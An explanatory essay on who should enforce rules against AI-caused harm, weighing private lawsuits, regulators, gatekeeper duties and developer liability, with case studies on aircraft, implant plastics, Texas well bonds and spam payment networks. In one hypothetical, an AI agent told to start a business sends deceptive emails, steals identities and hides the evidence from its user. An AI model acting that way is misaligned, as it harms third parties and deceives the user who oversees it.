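# Who should carry the burden of enforcing rules against AI-caused harm

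## Why the choice of enforcer matters

Enforcing rules against AI-caused harm means detecting a breach, proving it, and making someone stop or pay. Legislators and courts have long divided this work among several parties for cars, medicines and telephone fraud. Dividing it is harder for AI systems because a person who uses one to defraud or humiliate somebody may be anonymous, live abroad or own nothing. An AI agent (a program that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision) can also cause harm that no person chose.

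The burden can fall on four parties. Injured people carry it where they have a private right of action, which lets them, and not only the state, sue over a broken rule. In regulator enforcement, a public body such as a federal agency or a state attorney general issues orders, imposes fines or brings lawsuits. A platform duty requires intermediaries to block, remove or report harmful use by others. Intermediaries are businesses whose services the wrongdoer needs, such as phone carriers, banks, web hosts, app stores and social networks. Developer liability makes the company that built an AI system pay for harm that the system causes or helps others to cause. Legislators often combine these approaches.

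### A cloned voice on the telephone

Suppose a scammer abroad uses a commercial AI tool to copy a young man's voice from half a minute of speech in his online videos. The scammer calls the man's grandmother, a pensioner in Ohio, through a US phone carrier and asks for bail money in her grandson's voice. She sends $9,000. The same technique was used in January 2024, when automated calls imitating President Biden's voice reached voters in New Hampshire.

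The pensioner has the strongest reason to act but the least evidence. She knows when the call came, what number her phone displayed (which the scammer can fake) and where she sent the money, but she may never learn that a machine produced the voice. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes the same difficulty in a case where a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim cannot sue the developer if she doesn't know it played a part in the theft.

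A regulator can demand call records and see a pattern across thousands of complaints. It can fine or sue, and it has a budget for the work. But it usually acts after the money is gone, and its orders have little effect in countries that will not help enforce them.

The carrier knows which customer or other phone company handed it the call, and how many calls came from the same source that hour. It does not normally know what callers say. It can refuse the traffic, and it has a US address and US assets.

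The company behind the voice tool may hold the scammer's account details, his payment record and the recording he uploaded. It could have demanded proof that the speaker agreed to the copying, but it doesn't know whom the scammer will call. If he runs a downloadable model on his own computer, the developer has no account to close and no record to hand over. Developers also vary in their ability to pay, since a voice-cloning tool may come from a very large company or a start-up with a few months of cash.

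### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

How much a victim must prove against any of these parties depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist is liable if they were texting but not if they were driving carefully. In a case against the voice-cloning company, the two sides would argue over whether a reasonable company would have checked for the speaker's consent.

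*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) expresses the standard of care as a formula. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm an accident would cause. Society's total cost is *x + p(x)h*, and the best level of care, *x\**, minimizes it. If courts set reasonable care at *x\**, a company will spend exactly that much. Spending less would expose it to the whole expected harm, and spending more would gain it nothing, since *x\** is already enough to avoid liability.

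Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A demolition firm that follows every precaution and still shatters a neighbour's windows pays for the glass. Because the firm bears both its own costs and the harm, it too has reason to choose *x\**. The two rules differ in how much of the activity people undertake. Suppose each use of a tool requires $1 of safeguards and still leaves 50 cents of expected harm to strangers. Under negligence, a careful company pays only the $1, so it offers the tool for some uses that are worth less than their full cost of $1.50. Under strict liability, it has to take the full $1.50 into account.

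Courts rarely fix this through the negligence standard. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives the example of an SUV that runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all.

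In his other example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends deceptive emails, steals identities and hides the evidence from the user. The user took reasonable care. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that it failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, and there may be none. Strict liability would let them recover without naming one, but US courts have been slow to extend it. One form covers only abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges hesitate to add activities to that category and usually decline to apply the rule to a maker once the dangerous object has left its possession.

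Product liability is a separate body of law for defective goods. A product has a design defect when the whole product line is unreasonably dangerous and a safer design was practicable, as with a power saw sold without a blade guard. Failure to warn covers risks that buyers could not be expected to see, as when a medicine causes drowsiness but carries no advice about driving. The pensioner could argue that a voice cloner that accepts any recording has a defective design. A warning would not have helped her, because only the scammer could have read it. The rules differ between states, and some resemble negligence more than strict liability. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in May 2024, it was also unsettled whether software counts as a product. In the few US cases, the most common answer appeared to be no, unless the software was part of a physical object.

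Courts also tend not to hold a defendant responsible for a third party's deliberate misuse if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Public warnings about voice fraud make that defence weaker for AI companies every year. However, some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from claims over misuse that they could foresee.

### When a penalty deters

Deterrence is the prevention of harm by the prospect of having to pay or be punished for it. For a wrongdoer who weighs money against money, the condition is short:

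*chance of being held to account × the smaller of (penalty, reachable assets) > gain from the wrong*

Suppose that the scammer stands to gain $50,000 from a season of calls. The regulator can fine him $6 million and has a one in ten chance of identifying him and winning, but an American court could reach only $20,000 of his money. If he had to pay the whole fine, his expected loss would be $600,000. Because he can lose only $20,000, his expected loss is only $2,000, and he makes the calls. Doubling the fine would not stop him, and neither would certain detection, because $20,000 is still less than $50,000.

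When wrongdoers often escape, the usual advice is to raise the penalty. Shavell shows that if a court holds an injurer liable only with probability *q*, damages should be the harm divided by *q*, so that the expected payment equals the harm. If the probability is one in ten, damages should be ten times the harm. This works against a solvent company that dumps waste at night, but not against a scammer whose reachable assets would not cover even the ordinary damages.

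Legal scholars once used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" interchangeably, but *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) proposes separating them. The distinction matters for policy because each problem affects a different part of the formula. Better call tracing raises the chance that the scammer is held to account but doesn't change how much he can lose. A power to freeze his foreign accounts puts more of his assets within reach without making him easier to catch. In the example, better tracing alone could not deter him, because he has only $20,000 to lose and stands to gain $50,000. Freezing his foreign accounts alone would deter him only if they held more than $480,000, because his reachable assets would then exceed $500,000 and a one-in-ten chance of losing them would outweigh the gain.

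A party is judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay what a court or regulator orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that an injurer with $30,000 will treat liability of $100,000 exactly as it treats liability of $30,000. Such parties therefore take up dangerous activities too often and take too little care when they do. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant able to cause billions in losses, because its own loss stops at $100 million.

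A less obvious result in the paper is that negligence works better than strict liability when the injurer is poor. In a hypothetical example, a firm with only $30,000 has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $2,000 precaution would cut the chance to 6%. The precaution prevents $4,000 of expected harm, so the firm ought to take it. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the firm's own expected loss by only $1,200, from $3,000 to $1,800, so the firm skips it. Under negligence, the precaution removes the firm's liability altogether and saves it $3,000, so the firm takes it. If the firm had only $10,000, that saving would fall to $1,000 and negligence would fail as well.

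This weakens the simplest case for strict developer liability, at least for thinly funded developers. Large developers can pay for ordinary frauds many times over, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that damages cannot give a company an adequate financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Some proposals would therefore award punitive damages in smaller cases, so that developers pay in advance for catastrophic risk.

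Shavell finds a drawback in each remedy. Compulsory liability insurance makes injurers pay for the expected harm through their premiums, but if the insurer cannot observe how careful they are, they may take less care than an uninsured party with its own money at stake. A minimum-assets rule excludes firms that could easily pay for the average harm but not the worst case. Imprisonment deters people who have no money to lose, but it is expensive for the public and does little to deter a scammer abroad. The two remaining remedies, direct safety regulation and extending liability to parties connected with the injurer, rely on the other enforcers. Extended liability reduces risk to the degree that those parties have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does.

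### Liability or regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that decide between making parties pay for harm afterwards and regulating their conduct beforehand: whether private parties or the public authority know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay in full, whether it might never face a suit, and what each system costs to run. Better private knowledge favours liability, because companies that must pay for harm will look for precautions that a regulator has not thought of. Inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit favour regulation, which does not depend on a victim collecting damages. Shavell finds that running costs favour liability, and *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) argues that negligence costs less to enforce because inspectors must check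 everyone, including the many who will never cause harm, while courts examine only cases in which harm occurred.

In the telephone example, the factors favor liability for some defendants but not others. The scammer is hard to find and unable to pay, so a right to sue him is worth little. The carrier and a large developer are easy to find, can pay, and know far more about their own systems than an agency does. Liability seems much better suited to them, provided that they could have prevented the fraud. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation is best in general and that using both is usually better than using either alone. A regulator's minimum standard constrains those who would otherwise take risks in the hope of never paying damages, and liability gives the rest a reason to exceed the minimum.

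Recent arguments about AI divide along the same lines. Weil emphasizes knowledge, arguing that good rules are hard to write in advance because regulators lack expertise and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Liability, in his view, needs no such agreement and grows with the harm that actually occurs. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry more that those responsible for harm may be unable to pay or may never be sued. If forced to choose, they would pick regulation, with lawsuits filling the gap until it exists and supplementing it afterwards. Each position can be right for different harms. Weil's argument is the stronger one when a known developer's system does traceable damage of moderate size. It weakens as the damage becomes harder to trace or exceeds what the developer owns.

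Regulation is also useful because courts make mistakes. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that unpredictable verdicts discourage firms from useful activity. A safety standard set in advance can reduce this legal risk if compliance lowers the penalty or, in some situations, rules out a lawsuit. But a developer protected in this way has less reason to take precautions the standard leaves out.

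### Making a third party police others

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for holding private parties liable for wrongs they did not commit but can disrupt by withholding their cooperation. He was thinking of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the idea to the internet, where the person who posts harmful material is often hard to find and probably unable to pay damages.

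Kraakman set four conditions for making businesses prevent other people's misconduct. The misconduct must be serious and impossible to deter with any penalty the state can practicably impose on the wrongdoer. Businesses must lack enough reason to stop it without a legal duty. They must be able to stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer objects or could go to another business. And a legal rule must be able to make them detect it at reasonable cost. He also considered the costs to innocent third parties.

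The phone scam meets the first condition, since the scammer expects to lose $2,000 and gain $50,000. It also meets the second, because the carrier earns money on the calls and bears none of the victims' losses. The other two depend on how well the carrier's checks work. Suppose that scams over its network cost victims $1,000,000 a year. Checks would cost the carrier $150,000 and block some lawful calls, such as a clinic's appointment reminders, worth $100,000 to the people who miss them, for a total cost of $250,000. If the checks stop 60% of the harm, they save $600,000, and the duty produces a net gain of $350,000 a year. If scammers move to another carrier and the checks stop only 10%, they save $100,000, and the duty produces a net loss of $150,000. At these costs, the duty is worthwhile only if the checks stop more than 25% of the harm.

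The form of the duty matters almost as much as its effectiveness. If a carrier must pay for every scam that gets through, it will run any check that saves it more than the $150,000 it spends. A check that is 20% effective saves it $200,000, so the carrier will run it even though the total cost to the public is $250,000, because the people whose calls are blocked bear the rest. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani for the view that strict liability would lead online gatekeepers to block too much. A duty to run one named check leads to too little enforcement, because a carrier that runs it has complied, however many scams get through, and has no legal reason to try anything better.

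Experience with older gatekeepers supports some of this suspicion. According to Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, law firms, investment banks and accountants may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and they earn their income from the clients they are supposed to watch. A carrier whose best customers place calls in bulk is in a similar position. Badly drawn rules can also penalize gatekeepers for being vigilant. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability for a defamatory newsletter because a court believed the service could not screen what users uploaded. Four years later a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy did screen. Congress overrode the second ruling by statute in 1996.

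Gatekeeping also requires a point at which someone can control access. In 2006, observing file-sharing programs that worked without any central service, Zittrain predicted that people with a grievance would turn from the network to the people who wrote the software. Developers of voice-cloning models that run on a home computer are in that position, and they may be able to prevent misuse only before release.

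These arguments depend on facts that differ from case to case: who could be found, who could pay, and who could have prevented the harm cheaply. A fourth fact, what changed after enforcement, is the check on the other three, but it is the hardest to establish. If reports of scam calls fall by a third after carriers come under a duty, the scammers may have given up, or they may have switched to text messages.

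## Aircraft, medical implants and oil wells: what changes in liability did

A fall in accidents after a new law proves little by itself, because better technology or a recession may have caused it. Researchers can better judge a law's effect when it changes liability for some products but not for similar ones. If accidents fall by 10% among the products the law covers and stay level among the similar ones, the law is the most likely cause. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences.

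Liability changed suddenly and unevenly in three American industries between 1990 and 2002. Congress ended lawsuits against manufacturers over their old small aircraft. A bankruptcy left the suppliers of plastics for medical implants facing hundreds of lawsuits they had not expected. Texas made every oil and gas producer post a bond for cleaning up its wells. An AI company can resemble the aircraft maker, the plastics supplier or the small driller, depending on what it sells and how much money it has.

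### Owners of older aircraft

General aviation covers all civil flying outside the airlines. Its main American manufacturers, Cessna, Beech and Piper, began building small planes around 1930, and the planes last for decades. By the 1980s a company could face a lawsuit over any plane it had ever made. As the suits multiplied, annual sales of new aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt.

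In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred product liability claims against manufacturers over planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were more than 18 years old. The bar immediately covered about 65% of the fleet, and more planes reached the age limit each year. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the Act even though it took away their members' right to sue, because they worried that the manufacturers were disappearing.

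Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008) used the Act to test whether owners take more care when they can no longer sue. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear part of the loss. In their model, an accident costs *L* and the manufacturer pays a share *s* of it, so the owner bears only *(1 − s)L*. The owner keeps adding precautions as long as each costs less than it saves him personally.

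Suppose an accident costs $200,000 and the owner expects to recover 60% of that from the manufacturer. An extra inspection costs $500 and lowers the chance of an accident by half a percentage point, which reduces the expected cost of accidents by $1,000. The owner would save only $400, so he skips the inspection. Once he loses the right to sue, he would save the full $1,000, so he pays for the inspection.

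In most industries this effect is hard to measure, because the same change in the law also gives the manufacturer less reason to spend on safe design, so accidents could go up or down. Old aircraft avoid this problem. A manufacturer settles a model's design before selling it and can do almost nothing about a plane when it turns 18, so any change in accidents at that age should come from the people who own and fly the plane.

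Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 aircraft from a federal registry of more than 210,000. Half the sample had been in an accident, so they weighted it to restore the true proportions. Using data from 1982 to 2003, they compared older planes with younger ones before and after the Act, adjusting for model, year of manufacture, age and type of use. On average, a plane had a 0.74% chance of an accident each year. Losing the right to sue cut that chance by 0.084 percentage points, or about 11%. The estimate ranged from 10% to 19%, depending on how the calculation allowed for ageing. In Tabarrok's summary of the version published in 2012, Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), the figure is 13.6%.

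The result held up in most of the researchers' checks. Planes that turned 18 after 1994 lost their liability cover one year group at a time, and their accident rate fell by almost the same amount, 11.6%. When the researchers pretended that the law had passed in 1987, they found no fall. A narrower test, which compared only planes aged 17 with planes aged 19, showed a drop of about 15% that was not statistically significant.

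Owners seem to have flown differently once their planes became exempt from liability. In surveys of plane models, about 5% fewer aircraft were in active use after this change, and hours flown at night, which are more dangerous, fell by two-thirds. The surveys covered only two years after the Act, and a fall in total hours was too small to distinguish from chance. Evidence on precautions had to come from accident reports, which underrepresent careful pilots because they have fewer accidents. The researchers therefore looked at accidents that investigators blamed on the weather alone, since these can happen to anyone. In these accidents, pilots of exempt planes were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and 14.5% more likely to have had the plane inspected within the past year.

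Whether the Act saved lives is less clear. If every kind of accident had fallen by 11%, there would have been about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year. But when the 2008 paper separated accidents by type, only minor ones fell. These made up 12% of the total and appeared to vanish almost entirely, an effect Helland and Tabarrok considered too large to believe. According to Marginal Revolution, the published version found a more plausible pattern, in which both minor and major accidents declined where no mechanical failure was involved. Pilots can do the most to avoid those accidents.

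There is also evidence that liability made flying more dangerous by making new planes expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. Pilots kept flying older planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

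These findings show that when victims can prevent an accident themselves, compensating them for it can make them less careful. They don't rule out that liability had improved the planes' design, because manufacturers made those decisions long before the Act. Helland and Tabarrok also warn that owners of other products may not respond in the same way, because regulators supervise aviation closely and aircraft owners have plenty of safety information.

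Business users of AI are the closest equivalent to the aircraft owners. A company that gives an AI agent access to its bank account decides how much money the agent can move and whether an employee must approve each payment. If the developer had to refund every loss, the company would have less reason to set those limits. A pensioner who gets a call in her grandson's cloned voice could ring him back, but she didn't choose to use the voice tool and has no control over how it works. The aircraft study gives no reason to think that taking away her right to sue would make anyone safer.

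### Suppliers of plastics for implants

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared its implant in 1983, and surgeons liked it. A few years later they noticed that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990.

The patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had sold Vitek a plastic. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or over $60,000 per lawsuit. Each implant had contained five cents' worth of its material, and the sales had brought in a few thousand dollars in total. Patients could find DuPont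 and it could pay, but it had not helped design the implant and could have done little to prevent the failure except refuse to sell.

In January 1993, DuPont wrote to its customers complaining of "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with implant makers, and gave them a year to find another source of material for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo reprint the letter in the appendix to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped selling material for permanent implants in 1992, amid similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and most of these gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the other suppliers made customers promise to cover the suppliers' legal losses and prove they had the insurance to do so.

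Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show when a supplier will leave a market instead of raising its price. Suppose that the most any implant maker will pay for a unit of plastic is $1, and that demand falls evenly as the price rises. With no liability and no production cost, the supplier earns the most by charging 50 cents, and half of the implant makers buy. If each unit brings an expected legal cost of *l*, the most profitable price is *(1 + l)/2*. At 40 cents of legal cost, the price rises to 70 cents and only 30% of implant makers still buy. Once the legal cost passes $1, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves the market. It loses little if implants are a small part of its business. At the time, sales of these plastics for implants came to 0.005% of their sales to other industries.

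Galasso and Luo sorted 46,645 medical device patents into about 2,700 technical fields and counted a field as an implant field if at least 80% of its patents were for implants. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products might themselves have discouraged research. They compared implant fields with other medical device fields from 1985 to 1995. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends until 1990. After that, the average implant field produced about 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected from the trend in other devices, a drop of 36%. The gap widened every year as more suppliers withdrew. Applications to the FDA to sell new high-risk implants fell by about half, although that estimate is less precise.

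The evidence points mostly to the suppliers, rather than to patients losing confidence in implants or implant makers fearing lawsuits against themselves. Hospital data on 32 procedures showed no significant fall in demand for implants. Foreign companies faced the same American law when they sold in the United States, but they could more easily buy plastics from suppliers with few American assets to lose, and their patenting fell much less. Patenting by non-US applicants in Britain, France and Germany showed no significant drop. DuPont's own research on the plastics did not suffer either, since it could still sell them to other customers.

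In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers of raw materials and components for medical implants from liability unless they help design, test or produce the implant, or their material is itself dangerous or defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting by US firms returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo treat this recovery as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because implant makers had also been finding new suppliers and offering better insurance.

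The study put the value of the devices lost because of suppliers' fear of liability at no less than $4.1 billion a year. This estimate is rough and largely leaves out the harm those devices might have caused. Some might have failed as badly as Vitek's implants, and the study did not measure whether patients suffered fewer injuries in these years.

Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where the same thing could happen, because the harm is hard to predict and many of the companies building products are small enough for claims to bankrupt them. A start-up might, for example, pay a large developer $5,000 a year to use its general-purpose model in an app that sorts emergency patients. If the app misjudges several heart attacks and the start-up folds, the patients' families could sue the developer. Like DuPont, the developer could raise its price, ask every medical customer for proof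 of insurance, or forbid medical use. Safe medical start-ups would suffer along with careless ones, because the developer can't easily tell them apart.

The comparison with DuPont fails because a developer that runs its model on its own computers has more control over its product. DuPont sold a standard plastic that behaved as described, and once the plastic had shipped, DuPont could neither see what Vitek did with it nor change it. The developer can see the requests that come from the app, test the model on medical questions before selling access, refuse certain uses, and correct a mistake for all its customers in one update. If the model itself misjudges a heart attack, the fault also lies much more in the supplied component than it did with Vitek's implant. A law modelled on the 1998 Act would often leave such a developer liable, since the Act does not protect suppliers of defective material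 or those who help with the design.

Developers that publish their models for anyone to download are more like DuPont, because they can't see or stop how people use the models. But they still chose how to train the models and could have tested them before release. DuPont could leave the implant market at almost no cost, but an AI developer that earns much of its revenue from a risky use has a strong reason to make that use safer. Heavy developer liability is therefore most likely to eliminate uses that bring in little money and could lead to large claims.

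### Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves

DuPont was the wrong defendant in most of those cases. There is an older dispute about whether product liability works when it reaches the right one, the company that designed the product. The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1990 that American product liability was so extreme and uncertain that it held back innovation, and called for a complete overhaul. Defenders of liability reply that a company that must pay for injuries will look for designs that cause fewer of them.

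How much liability improves safety depends partly on what else pushes a company towards it. If buyers can judge the risk, they will pay more for a safer product or go to a competitor, so lawsuits add expense without much further protection. In economic theory, liability matters more when buyers underestimate the danger or can't see it, or when competition is so intense that companies gain little from a good reputation. Regulation can also do some of what liability does, as Shavell's comparison of the two systems implies.

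Until recently there was little evidence on either side. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) reviews two earlier statistical studies that count against Porter's view. Large US companies that spent more on liability insurance in the 1980s also spent more on research, and patents for medical devices fell in states that reduced doctors' liability. The link between insurance and research is only a correlation, and companies with ambitious products may need more of both.

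Galasso and Luo then examined lawsuits aimed directly at manufacturers, using data on 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Large groups of lawsuits over one type of device took about seven years on average. While a firm was fighting one, its chance of applying to sell a new device of that type fell by about 40%. Competitors making the same type of device also slowed down, but by less. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, the firms' other devices were unaffected, and their patenting did not slow. One reason for the delay is that a redesigned product can serve as evidence that the old one was defective, so lawyers advise care about making changes during a case.

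Devices that firms introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones. Fewer of the reported problems with them involved death or serious injury, and the firms filed more patents related to safety. This is the best evidence of the group that liability can improve design, and it suggests that the downside is a delay in one product line. But it comes from an industry with an active regulator and wealthy defendants, and a firm may improve a device as much because of bad publicity as because of damages.

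The study also shows how much private lawsuits depend on what a regulator publishes. Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA collected some reports of device failures, covering 100 types of product, in a system closed to the public. Galasso and Luo found that whether such information was available significantly affected how likely lawsuits were. Lawsuits over devices approved under the FDA's most demanding process also declined after the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that such approval overrides claims under state law. Victims of a faulty AI system would also depend on published information, since a user who receives bad medical advice can't tell whether thousands of others received it too.

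### Bonds for Texas drillers

All these companies had money, or at least a supplier with money. Many Texas oil and gas producers have neither. In data from 1996 to 2002, a fifth of producers had annual revenue below about $27,000, and four fifths had less than about $1.05 million. Drilling can cause explosions and pollute groundwater, and producers have to plug wells that stop producing, because an open well can contaminate the water around it. A company that is nearly out of money can instead dissolve and leave the well to the state, which then has to pay for the "orphan" well. Texas knew who the drillers were, and they could have prevented the damage cheaply, but they could not pay for it afterwards.

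Texas had required bonds from some producers since 1991, and a 2001 law extended the rule to all of them. A producer can deposit cash or other assets, but one with little money normally buys a surety bond, under which an insurer promises to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, if the producer disappears without cleaning up. Suppose a driller with $20,000 has a well that will cost $50,000 to plug. Without a bond, he can lose at most $20,000 by walking away. The insurer of a $50,000 bond would have to pay the state if he did, so it will charge him a higher premium if he looks likely to walk away, or refuse to cover him.

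Shavell objected to compulsory insurance because the insurer may not see how careful its client is. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, argues that a bond can do some good even then. Producers take no more care, but each pays a premium that reflects the average damage from such operations. The premium works like a tax, and some of the operations that cause more harm than they are worth close down.

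Texas phased in the rule from March 2002. Each producer had to comply when its annual licence next came up for renewal, and its renewal month depended on when it had first applied. Producers could not choose the month, and those renewing in January looked much like those renewing in July. Boomhower could therefore test the rule's effects by comparing producers that already needed a bond with similar producers that did not need one yet, using records of every oil and gas producer in the state.

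About 6% of producers left the industry immediately, raising the exit rate almost 70% above normal. They were mostly small and more likely to have a poor environmental record. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* follows producers that were already active before 1997. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7%. The firms in the smallest 80% that stayed cut their oil production by about 4%, while the largest producers, who account for most of the oil, did not cut theirs. In the years just before and after the year the rule took effect, small firms' output did not change measurably when their licences came up for renewal.

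Many small producers transferred their sites shortly before their own deadline. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and that the part that disappeared was expensive to produce and may have done more harm than good.

Pollution fell as well. Companies leaving the industry abandoned a total of about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of the state's rules fell by about 23%. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, shows that violations of water protection rules declined among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on exits and production because it mainly compares the years before and after the rule. But a general improvement in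 the industry would probably have reduced violations among large drillers too.

The change in Texas law is unusually good evidence for Shavell's theory of judgment-proof firms because it had large effects on small companies and almost none on large ones, which already had enough at stake to take care. It also showed that some small companies had survived only because they could leave their costs to others.

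The bond did not solve the problem permanently. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*, puts Texas's bill for plugging and cleaning up orphan wells at a record $202 million. A bond covers only a fixed sum, so it can fall short as the work becomes more expensive. Wells also tend to end up with the companies least able to pay. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found that low-value wells are especially likely to pass to low-value firms. After a transfer, the wells produce about as much as similar ones, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

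### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

Lawmakers already require insurance or bonds in several trades where a small company can do expensive damage. Boomhower lists taxi firms in most US states, building contractors, landfills and the owners of underground chemical tanks. Thinly funded AI developers are obvious candidates for the same requirement. For example, a developer worth $5 million might have a product with a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. If $200,000 of extra testing halved that risk, it would prevent $250,000 of expected harm but save the developer only $25,000, because the developer can lose no more than $5 million.

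Suppose the law makes the developer buy $50 million of cover. If the insurer can check the testing, it can lower the premium by $250,000, and the developer will do the tests. Otherwise the premium stays the same and the developer saves nothing by testing. The rule would still force the developer to pay about $500,000 a year for the risk, which might lead it not to sell the product. A large part of the benefit in Texas seems to have come this way, from small producers leaving.

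Texas had several advantages that an AI scheme would have to create. Every producer needed a licence, so the state could refuse to renew it without a bond. A developer in another country, or an individual who publishes a modified model online, has no licence that a state could withhold. An oil well also stays in one place, and plugging it costs a limited and fairly predictable amount. Insurers could look up how often a driller had broken the rules. They have no such history for an AI model released last month, and the harm from it could range from one customer's loss to damage that no company could cover. A bond large enough to cover ordinary losses would do little to deter developers from risking a rare disaster.

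Compulsory insurance also does nothing about people who misuse a system. A scammer abroad will not buy a policy, so insurance helps his victims only if the law first makes the developer responsible for what he does. The developer then faces the same problem as DuPont. If it must insure against every customer's misuse, it may decide some customers are not worth having, particularly small ones in medicine or finance.

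A bond would change little for large AI developers, except in a disaster they could not pay for. Its main effect would be to push out small developers and move their business to larger ones. In Texas, that shift reduced pollution because the larger drillers had better records. Among AI developers, it would reduce harm only if the larger companies are also more careful, and the larger companies build the most capable systems.

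## Offshore websites: payment, blocking and hosting duties

Texas could make oil drillers post bonds because every driller needed a state licence, but a website run from abroad needs no licence from the country where its victims live. It still needs a registrar to sell it a domain name, a host to store its pages, internet providers to carry them to readers and, if it sells anything, a bank to collect the money. Since 2010, courts, prosecutors and private companies have put pressure on several of these businesses, and researchers have measured some of the results.

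### The banks behind spam

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced the parts of the spam business that most people never saw, beyond the email itself. In one example, a network of hijacked computers sent out an advertisement for Viagra on October 27, 2010. The link led to a domain name bought from a Russian registrar nine days earlier, and to a shop on a machine in Brazil. The checkout page came from a computer in Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later a parcel arrived from Chennai in India.

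The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and picked out the shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Forty-five organizations ran most of these shops. The spammers only advertised the shops, typically for a commission of 30% to 50% on each sale. The researchers then tried to place 120 orders, each with a new prepaid Visa card. Banks authorized 76 of the orders, and the card issuer supplied records of which bank had collected each payment.

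Only 13 banks appeared in those records, and three of them served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. That figure is based on how heavily spammers advertised each shop, because the researchers could not see its sales.

Domain registration also looked fairly concentrated, as one Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the names. But a seller who lost a domain could buy another for under a dollar, and could run a shop through hijacked computers that cost as little as half a cent each in bulk. A shop needed a merchant account to take cards, and a new one took days or weeks to arrange. Few banks would knowingly open one for this trade. Levchenko and colleagues therefore thought the bank was the best place to intervene.

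Losing an account also cost the seller money it had already earned. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless* that banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A shop with sales of $500,000 a month could therefore have $300,000 held back after six months.

Few people were applying this kind of pressure when Levchenko and colleagues did their research. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on counterfeits and online pharmacies and raised its fines. Brand owners and payment companies had also agreed, in talks with the White House, on a faster way to handle complaints. A brand owner would order its own product from a suspect shop, use the card records to identify the shop's bank, and complain to the card network. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the network then warned the bank, which had to contest the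 complaint, stop the sales or face rising fines.

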